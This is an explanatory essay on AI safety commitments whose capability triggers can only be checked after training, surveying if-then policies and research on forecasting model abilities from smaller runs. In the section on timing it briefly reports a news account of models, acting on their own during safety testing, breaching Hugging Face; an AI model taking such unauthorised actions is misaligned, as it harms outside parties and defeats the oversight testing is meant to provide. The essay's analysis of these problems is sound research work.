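# Safety commitments whose triggers can be checked only after acting

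## What it means for a trigger to be observable only after the act

Many safety commitments have the form "we will not do A if fact F holds". For some of them, the only way to find out whether F holds is to do A, or at least to start doing it. The main example is in artificial intelligence, where developers have promised not to train models with certain dangerous abilities, but can test for such an ability only in a trained model. Medicine has the same difficulty, since researchers can learn how people react to a new drug only by giving it to people. So does civil engineering, where engineers may not learn how strong the ground around a tunnel is until digging is under way.

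Suppose a developer promises in good faith not to train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless its security is good enough to protect the model from theft. During training, the security work falls a few months behind. When training ends, testers find that the model can guide a novice through the hard steps. The developer has broken its promise, but nobody at the company knew this would happen until the test results came in, when it was too late to stop training.

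A training run is the long computation, often lasting months, that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through, which testers can examine before training continues. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as a set of biology questions or a trial in which beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full abilities, for instance by training away its refusals or giving it software tools. Post-training is the further training and tooling after the main run, and it can raise abilities considerably.

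Effective compute measures progress on a single scale. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, effective compute rises K-fold when performance improves as much as it would have if the baseline model had been trained with K times as much computation. A developer that doubles its training computation and finds a training method twice as efficient raises effective compute about fourfold.

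A checkpoint is a poor substitute for the finished model. Anthropic (2023) pointed out that a partly trained model may test badly because its fine-tuning is incomplete, or because performance does not rise in proportion to the computation used during a training run.

### If-then commitments since 2023

The promise in the example is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described one in detail in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In it, the capability is being able to advise a malicious person well enough that an attempt to produce and release a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success. A developer with such a model may release it only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely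 to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy "or even store" the model. The ban on storage creates the problem, because a developer begins storing a model when it begins training it. Karnofsky added that the commitment probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of safety commitments triggered by a model's abilities, and Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind on September 19. Anthropic tied sets of safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protection, and promised to pause training before a model became too dangerous for the security protecting it. Anthropic also conceded that it would be difficult to avoid ever training a model past a threshold, because models come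 in discrete sizes, testing in the middle of a run takes effort, and serious tests take a long time. In October 2023, UK government guidance described much the same practice of setting thresholds and safeguards in advance and being ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Before training there is no model to assess, so much depends on what "as appropriate" means.

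Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by that December. Nine of the twelve had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had them for halting development. Amazon's central promise, for example, covers only deployment, which avoids the difficulty by leaving training unrestricted. Regulators have also adopted this form of commitment. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed with development only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic itself gave up its unilateral commitment to pause.

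### Fact, action and three moments

In a safety commitment, the trigger condition is the fact that obliges someone to act or refrain, and the committed action is the action that the commitment restricts. A late-observed trigger is a trigger condition that can be checked only by taking some or all of the committed action.

The definition uses three moments: *a*, when the action begins; *o*, the earliest moment at which anyone can establish the fact the trigger depends on; and *h*, the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. The damage may come later than *h*. If a thief copies a model in March but doesn't use it until autumn, *h* falls in March. A trigger is late-observed when *o* would come after *a* no matter how long the developer delayed the action. This excludes facts the developer could learn by waiting, such as the result of a study due in June. It includes facts that waiting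 can't reveal, such as what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do.

"Establish" here means more than "estimate". Before a training run, a developer can use smaller models or the previous one to estimate what the new model will be able to do, and the estimate may be good. But a promise about what the model can do differs from a promise about what the developer thought it could do.

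A developer can take part of the action by training a model to a checkpoint and testing it, but the test shows only what that checkpoint can do. If the checkpoint already has the ability, the developer has broken a promise never to train a model with it. Otherwise, the finished model might still have it. The developer can stop training there and be as confident that it kept its promise as its tests allow, but it won't learn how much further it could safely have gone.

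### Vague, costly and hidden triggers

Commitments go wrong in other ways that look similar from outside and need different cures.

Some triggers are so vague that it remains unclear, even after the action, whether they have been met. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) cites phrases from company policies, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance", that leave testers a lot of room to decide what to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so loosely worded that a reader would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Better drafting can help up to a point, but test results can also be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue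 strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either.

Other triggers are expensive to measure. The ideal experiment in the Carnegie Endowment primer, which nobody can run, would tell capable people without relevant expertise to produce and release a weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the two groups. A developer could instead have participants work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar technical challenges, but this is slow and expensive. Giving the model exam questions is cheap, but the questions are much easier than the real task. Karnofsky proposed defining "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so, and designing cheap tests as prerequisites, so that a model that fails a cheap test would very probably fail the hard one.

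Money and time solve this problem for a model that already exists, but not for one that doesn't. Even for an existing model, an expensive test may not finish until after the developer has trained the next one. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

A trigger can also be visible to the developer but hidden from everyone else. The Seoul signatories agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers who should learn what and when, which that commitment leaves open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose misalignment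 or automated-research risks well beyond those of the models it has already analysed in public.

Disclosure can solve the problem of a trigger hidden from outsiders, but not that of a trigger observed late, because the developer has nothing to disclose until the action is under way. Each problem makes the other worse. An outsider who hears in June that a model crossed a threshold in April can't easily tell whether the developer could not have known sooner or chose not to look.

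### One threshold, three actions

Whether a trigger can be observed only after the act depends as much on the act as on the fact being checked. For the bioweapons threshold in the opening example, the answer is different for each of training, internal use and public release.

When a commitment restricts training, a trigger that depends on testing the model can be observed only after the act. The model must exist, at least as a checkpoint, before anyone can test it, and by then its existence is already a hazard. Anthropic recognised this in 2023 by separating containment risks, which come from possessing a powerful model, from deployment risks, which come from using one.

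For public release, the same trigger can be checked in advance. The developer already has the finished model, and testers can spend weeks on it and its safeguards before any customer uses it. Most product safety works this way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main risk is to the consumer, so testing before sale is early enough.

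Internal use is an intermediate case. A developer can test a finished model before giving it to staff, and for many abilities those tests will be informative soon enough. But the more closely a test resembles real work, the closer running it comes to using the model. The wording of existing rules seems to reflect this. METR recommends testing before "widespread internal usage". California's Senate Bill 53 covers decisions to use a model "extensively internally", and Google DeepMind reviews "large scale internal deployments" of models that can accelerate AI research, in passages that METR collected. These qualifiers all leave room for a little use beforehand, which lets a developer find out what the model can do.

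Late knowledge is tolerable if the developer can still act on it, which means that *o* + *r* must come before *h*, where *r* is the time the developer needs to respond. Suppose a company tests its model within a week of the end of training and needs two days to secure or erase the weights. If the best thieves would need another month to get in, the company has broken the letter of its promise but still served the promise's purpose. With weak security, *h* could fall on any day of the training run, even before the first test.

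Training is a difficult case because a company that stops training a model still has the weights, which can still be stolen, as METR notes in a footnote. Taking a model off public access or ending its internal use does end the risk from that use.

Sometimes *o* and *h* coincide. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI models, acting on their own during safety testing, had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a case like that, the damage itself is the evidence, so no response can come soon enough to prevent it.

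### Three cases at the edge

If thieves copy a checkpoint in the sixth week of a training run and the developer first tests the model in the eighth, the trigger is late-observed. *h* precedes *o*, and the developer can't get the copy back. The stolen checkpoint might not show the ability being tested, since it is unfinished, but the thieves can do some of the remaining training themselves. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a model as over the threshold if post-training costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost would bring out the ability, and the rule applied at every stage of training. In the 2025 version, Anthropic left headroom for improvements that someone might make to a model stolen in the months after testing, and admitted that estimating such effects was very difficult. The relevant fact in a theft is therefore what a competent stranger could make of the weights, which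 is harder to observe than a checkpoint's score.

Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, doesn't find it, releases the model, and learns four months later that the model has it. If testers could have found the ability earlier with better prompts or more patience, the trigger was observable before release and the testing failed. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, lists adequate elicitation as one of them. OpenAI, in a passage that METR quotes, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

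Someone may instead have invented a new technique in the meantime. Then the discovery came late, but the release did not produce it, because the technique would have worked just as well on an unreleased copy. The case meets the definition only if the discovery needed the release itself, for example because it took a million users trying odd things. In practice, a developer may be unable to tell which of these happened, and one with careless testers has every reason to claim that the discovery required that many users.

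A drug's first human dose fits the definition most cleanly. The fact is how the drug affects people, the action is giving it to a person, and animal studies provide only an estimate. The patient may be harmed at the same moment the effect is observed. This is acceptable because the first dose can be small and go to a single volunteer, so any harm falls mostly on someone who agreed to the risk. A training run can also start small, but a stolen model endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and *h* may pass without anyone noticing.

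### Four repairs

A developer that wants to keep such a clause has four main options while the fact is still unknown. It can forecast the fact, for instance with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to the computation or data used in training. It can proceed in steps and test at intervals, so that any overshoot stays small. It can treat a well-founded belief about the coming model as the trigger, so that the obligation begins before the model exists. Or it can accept that it will learn the fact late and impose duties that begin then, such as locking down the weights, which helps only if the fact becomes known before *h*.

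## Forecasting a model's test scores from smaller training runs

If a developer could forecast a model's abilities well enough, it could check whether a commitment allowed the training before starting it. Developers already make such forecasts for commercial reasons. A large run is too expensive to repeat, so they want to know beforehand how good the model will be and which design to fund. Researchers have therefore published a good deal about how to forecast and how large the errors are. Most of this work concerns the average error, but a safety commitment fails when a model turns out much better than forecast, even if that happens rarely.

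### From computation to loss to a test score

The usual forecast has two steps. In the first, the developer trains a series of small models, known as a ladder, using the same methods and mix of data as the planned model but far less computation. For each one it records the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in documents it hasn't seen. It then fits a curve through the results:

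L = aC^(-b) + c

L is the loss, C is the computation, and the developer chooses a, b and c to fit the small models' losses. The floor, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent, b, sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks, with each tenfold increase in computation dividing it by 10^b. The forecast loss is the curve's value at the planned computation.

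The second step converts the loss into a test score. The developer plots the scores of existing models against their losses and fits an S-shaped curve. Scores stay at the level of guessing while the loss is high, then climb steeply as it falls and level off near the top. If the small models in the ladder all score at the level of guessing, the developer needs larger models, its own or other people's, to find out where the climb begins.

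In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, gets losses of 3.00, 2.65 and 2.40, and plans a run with 10,000 units. The loss fell by 0.35 and then by 0.25, so each drop is the previous one divided by 1.4, which makes b about 0.146. Two more tenfold steps should bring drops of 0.18 and 0.13, for a forecast loss of 2.09. On earlier models, the score on a four-choice test, in percent, was 25 + 75/(1 + e^(10(L − 2.10))), so the forecast score is 64 percent.

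Suppose the second model had a lucky random start, and its loss would otherwise have been 2.66. The drops become 0.34 and 0.26, and b falls to about 0.117.

| Computation | Loss, first fit | Score, first fit | Loss, corrected fit | Score, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% | 3.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.65 | 25% | 2.66 | 25% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 29% | 2.40 | 29% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.22 | 42% | 2.20 | 45% |
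| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.09 | 64% | 2.05 | 72% |

An error of 0.01 in one small run grows to 0.02 after a tenfold extrapolation and to about 0.045 after a hundredfold one. The second curve converts that 0.045 into an error of eight percentage points in the predicted score, because the planned model lies on the curve's steepest part. If the commitment sets its threshold at 70 percent, the developer will start the run believing it is allowed and then cross the threshold.

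Suppose the developer knows the floor and the curve is correct at the largest small run. If the planned run uses R times as much computation as that run, an error of d in the exponent throws off the predicted loss above the floor by a factor of R^d. When d is 0.03, the error is about 7 percent for a tenfold extrapolation and 15 percent for a hundredfold one. In practice the floor is uncertain too. In the example, the fitted floor moves from about 1.78 to about 1.56, because over a short range a low floor with a slow decline looks much like a high floor with a fast one.

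Leaving out the floor is worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on Pythia, a public family of models. Without a floor, the forecast loss for the model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) was 0.50 too low. Adding the floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 22 percent to 6 percent, though only to 10 percent for a version of the family trained on data with duplicates removed. For a safety commitment, the error from omitting the floor is at least a cautious one, because a loss forecast that is too low makes the coming model look more capable than it will be.

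### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. The forecast was highly accurate. OpenAI made it without looking at partial results from the GPT-4 run, but shortly after the run started, which was too late to help OpenAI decide whether to start it.

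OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions, directly from training computation. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems fell roughly as a power of computation, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

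The method works only on tasks that small models sometimes solve. Developers cannot estimate a pass rate close to zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This limit matters a great deal for safety because models may well never succeed at a dangerous task until shortly before the ability appears, which leaves the developer nothing to extrapolate.

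GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so extending that trend would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but it did very well. OpenAI used the case to illustrate that some capabilities remain hard to predict. The task is harmless, but the forecast would have been far too low, which is the kind of error that people writing a safety commitment have to worry about.

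### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the stage of scoring at which predictability is lost. They used five families of public models and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely the result tracked training computation at every stage of the calculations that turn a model's raw output into a score.

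A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it might write. This is similar to the loss, but for a single question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this log probability and computation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions.

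The next stage converts the logarithm back into a probability. This changes the scale but not the order of the models, so rank correlations stay the same.

Most of the drop in correlation comes at the next step. Only the listed answers count in a multiple-choice test, so the tester divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed answers. After Schaeffer and colleagues did this, only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also change as models grow, and usually rise.

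Suppose a question has two listed answers. A small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.010 and the wrong one 0.005, with the rest spread over everything else it might write. The correct answer has 67 percent of the two answers' combined probability. A larger model gives them 0.030 and 0.040. The correct answer's probability has tripled, as expected from the scaling law, but its share has dropped to 43 percent, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

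The last stage scores the model 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise, which further weakens the connection with computation. If the correct answer out of four has a 40 percent share, the model scores 1 when the other three have 20 percent each, but 0 when one of them has the remaining 60 percent. The Brier score, a smoother measure that adds up the squared errors in the shares, preserves most of the connection that is left at this stage, but it can't restore what the previous stage lost.

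Schaeffer and colleagues explain why these fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct answer, so there is no reason for these effects to balance. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question. They found some encouraging evidence that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers rise together, but for any given probability of the correct answer, those of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate the wrong answers' probabilities accurately.

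This explanation covers multiple-choice tests. When a model has to write a working program, there are no listed wrong answers, which may partly explain why OpenAI's coding forecast was so accurate.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a model's loss predicts its task scores. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results, and checked whether scores on each task followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. They did on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed suddenly.

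The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks whose scores fit one simple form, and a better method could forecast more of them. A task on which scores stay flat and then climb counts as a failure, although an S-shaped curve might describe it well once someone has seen the climb. The models were existing research models, much smaller than the ones that safety commitments are about.

Lourie and colleagues also found, perhaps more important for a developer, that trends can differ between research groups. They compared ten tasks that two groups had both used, and the trends differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve, though the groups differed only in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show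 the trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. So a developer can't apply a published scaling law to its own models without establishing the relationship again with its own data, its own test format and, ideally, models that cover a wide range.

### Forecasting something smoother than the score

Several newer methods do not extrapolate the test score directly. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, built a series of models called Delphi with computation budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, reports that the team used runs with 300 times less computation to forecast the largest model's loss. The team registered the forecast in advance, and it came within 0.2 percent. For test scores, Marin first forecasts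 a smooth quantity, such as the log-probability of each answer choice, and then converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other organisations' models. Below about 10^21 operations, accuracy stays near chance even though the probabilities improve steadily. The description gives no error figures for the test-score forecasts.

Another approach is to make the test easier for small models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's method to the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the forecaster can choose k to make the trend more predictable. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions, fits accuracy as a function of both computation and the amount of help, and uses the fit to forecast scores without hints. Its tests include the Delphi ladder. Both methods help with the near-zero pass rates that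 OpenAI had to leave out, though the second assumes that abilities small models show with hints will appear predictably in larger models without them.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, sorted the questions into groups of similar difficulty, partly for a mathematical reason. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is roughly e^(-loss), where the loss is measured on the correct answer, and the average of e^(-loss) over many questions differs from e^(-average loss). If two questions have losses of 0.1 and 3.9, the average loss is 2, which suggests a success rate of 14 percent, but the true average is 46 percent because the model nearly always gets the first question right. The gap shrinks when the questions in a group are about equally hard.

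They ran their small models on each question many times and grouped questions whose pass rates rose in similar ways. They fitted a curve to each group, discarded the groups that showed no usable trend, and extrapolated the rest. They then estimated the score on the whole test from the score on the groups they had kept. The small models had between 122 million and 12 billion parameters. The target had 70 billion and used about 27 times the computation of the largest small model. The errors below, in percentage points, are for eight tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, reading and knowledge.

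| Method | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Score extrapolated directly from computation | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Pass rate over many attempts | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Loss first, then score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Difficulty groups, no reference model | 3.96 | 8.80 |
| Difficulty groups, with a large reference model | 1.63 | 2.38 |

The errors in the bottom row are impressively small (the paper's abstract gives an average of 1.36), but the method needed another large model to achieve them. Its last step, going from the predictable questions to the whole test, uses that model's scores to estimate how results on the two are related. Xu and colleagues used either an in-house model or Qwen2-72B, a public model about as large as their target. Without such a model, as the row above shows, the average error more than doubled, and both the average and the worst error were larger than those of extrapolating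 the score directly from computation. A developer about to train the most capable model in the world most needs a forecast but has no equally capable model to use as a reference.

Xu and colleagues list other limits. They had not fully explored models that activate only some of their parameters for each word, a common design in large models. They left out the last phase of training, when high-quality data can raise scores quickly, and their theory doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering.

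Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made forecasts from about 100 existing public models instead of training a series of smaller ones. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, which makes them hard to put on one curve. But the researchers found that a few underlying dimensions of ability account for most of the differences in scores, and that a model's position on those dimensions predicts its results on harder tests. They could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps, from its results on simpler tests. The method costs very little and covers a wide range of models. Its weakness for a late-observed trigger is that the forecaster needs the new model's results on the simpler tests or, if the model hasn't been trained yet, has to assume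 how efficient it will be.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used computation to predict results that were already known. Its predictions were moderately accurate for the combined score on many tests and less accurate for individual tasks, though still better than guesswork. A commitment about biological weapons depends on a few specific abilities, so it can't use a combined score.

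In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how scores develop, instead of choosing a formula. The team included all three researchers who produced the count of 46 tasks, and their method is partly a response to that count. They trained the network on the records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though they had given the curve the true later losses. The curve's error was about four times as large on model families unlike the ones used for fitting as it was on familiar ones.

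The network needs data from the first 20 percent of a training run to predict the rest, much as reactor operators extrapolate from readings taken on the way to start-up. A developer could therefore use it to decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one. This is useful if the weights are still harmless a fifth of the way through.

### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

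A ladder forecasts how a model will score after pretraining, the main training run on a huge collection of text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Much of recent models' ability to reason at length and use software tools comes from this stage, and for years there was no accepted way to forecast its effects.

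Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). They fitted the pass rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended to 100,000 closely matched the actual results. For a larger model, the curve was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

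These forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two or three within a single run, on mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems. They are much more limited than predictions of a new model's abilities from much smaller models. The ceiling also depended on technical choices. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that were ahead early on had lower ceilings. A developer that improves its method after making a forecast will need a new forecast.

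*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) partly fills the gap. It reports that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and predicts that score better than the score just before reinforcement learning. In principle, a developer could forecast the loss from a ladder of smaller runs, then forecast the final score from the loss. The paper also reports that the score's ceiling can't be estimated reliably unless the run is long enough to approach it. Most of the paper's runs covered only the early part of the curve, where a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits well enough.

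A straight line of that kind doesn't show where the gains will end. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a training method that sustains such steady gains for a long time. The final score therefore depends on how long the company decides to continue training, and a forecast made before training would have to include that decision.

Some work also forecasts performance during post-training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) measures a quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy at successive checkpoints and extrapolates it to a later one. Across five tests, the correlation with actual results averaged 0.84, which is good for deciding which checkpoint is better but rather loose for deciding whether a model will stay under a limit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which deals with systems other than language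 models, described research on the subject as still scarce in October. It found that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in computation. These power laws help a developer plan a run but don't predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

### Who publishes forecasts before training

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped others would do the same. Marin now does this for loss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) describes a forecast it made in addition to the Delphi one. Before launching the run, Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model beat the forecast. That is good news for a builder, but in a safety commitment, underestimating a model is an error in the dangerous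 direction, though this one was probably small.

None of the leading companies appears to publish such forecasts before training, although they very likely make them. One obstacle is that a forecast can reveal a company's plans. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training computation, citing competition as well as safety, and a forecast stated as a function of computation would have revealed some of that information. A company could avoid disclosing its plans early by giving the forecast to an outside evaluator, or by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and releasing the file itself later. Without such a record, outsiders can't distinguish a forecast made in good faith that turned out wrong from one written after seeing the results.

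### An upper bound with known coverage

A developer deciding how to spend its budget can accept errors in both directions if they are small on average, but one that has promised to stay below a threshold needs an upper bound, meaning a score that the finished model will exceed no more than, say, 5 percent of the time. It also needs a good reason to believe the 5 percent. If the bound is below the threshold, the run can go ahead. Most of the methods above give no figure for coverage, the statistical term for the share of cases in which such a bound holds.

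The main exception is the neural network. Hu and colleagues had it produce a range that should contain the true score 80 percent of the time, and it did so 77.6 percent of the time. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, about one score in nine lands above the range. The 77.6 percent figure is an average over many tasks, and the size of the prediction error varies a lot between them. The average error was about half a point on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and more than five points on BoolQ. A developer whose threshold depends on a test like BoolQ would want to know how often the range contains the true score on that test.

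Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction, which guarantees that a bound will hold at a chosen rate without assuming any particular curve. In the simplest version, the developer works out how far each past result exceeded its forecast, then adds to the new forecast an error from that set large enough to give the chosen rate. A 95 percent bound requires at least 19 past cases, and with exactly 19 the developer has to add the largest error. Few developers have trained 19 large models. They could count many tests on each model, but those errors aren't independent, since a model whose loss is lower than forecast will tend to score higher than forecast on many tests.

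The guarantee also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, as if all were drawn from the same pool. A run that is larger than any before it and uses a new training method breaks that assumption. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses public models to estimate the upper edge of the scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. For most kinds of test, that edge has stayed stable as new models have come out. In mathematics it keeps rising, so a bound based on older models would have been too low for newer ones with the same computation.

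A bound that holds under these conditions will be wide. In the invented example, the developer forecast 64 percent against a threshold of 70. If it had added nine points, roughly the worst error of the loss-based method in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, its bound would have been 73 and it would not have started the run. That would have been the right decision, since the corrected forecast was 72. But the same rule would also stop a run that was going to score 62, and a company that loses a few runs this way will want to narrow the bound. The bound also applies only to a model that gets the same post-training and elicitation as the models used to fit the curve, and a developer may well improve both before the run ends.

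## From test scores to dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that its new model will score 64 percent on a biology exam. The commitment concerns whether the model could help a novice make a weapon, which the score may not show. Some abilities appear abruptly, after smaller models have shown no sign of them, and tests designed to give early warning can miss them. A model that answers safely in thousands of tests may still give a dangerous answer once in a million uses. Other people may also later find cheap ways to make the model more capable.

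### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, nobody can forecast an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This worried people in AI safety because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

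A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and its probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly p^L. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score for five-token answers climbs from 3 percent to 59 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The same models can therefore appear to leap suddenly on the first measure while improving steadily on the second.

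They checked this on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters. The jumps disappeared when they counted errors within each answer instead of fully correct answers. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, so the original test had been too short to detect its rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

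Other researchers have disputed this. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporated" and calls one of the paper's cutoffs for emergence notably stringent. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) saw abrupt gains on two standard tests even when they measured the probability of the correct answer, a smooth quantity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous changes in continuous measurements taken inside small models. So scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

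A safety commitment can't switch to a more lenient scoring rule, because an attempt to make a weapon fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attempt has 20 essential steps, and a model's help makes each one succeed independently with the same probability. At 80 percent per step, the whole attempt succeeds about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 67 percent. Testers who ran the whole task 100 times with the 80 percent model would have nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes. They could anticipate the rise by measuring each step separately, provided they knew what the steps were.

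### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Snell and colleagues asked whether models that all score at chance hold enough information to predict when a later model will do better. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, meaning earlier in their development, than models that see only a few examples in their instructions. More fine-tuning data moves the starting point earlier still, and the researchers fitted a curve to this shift:

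E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

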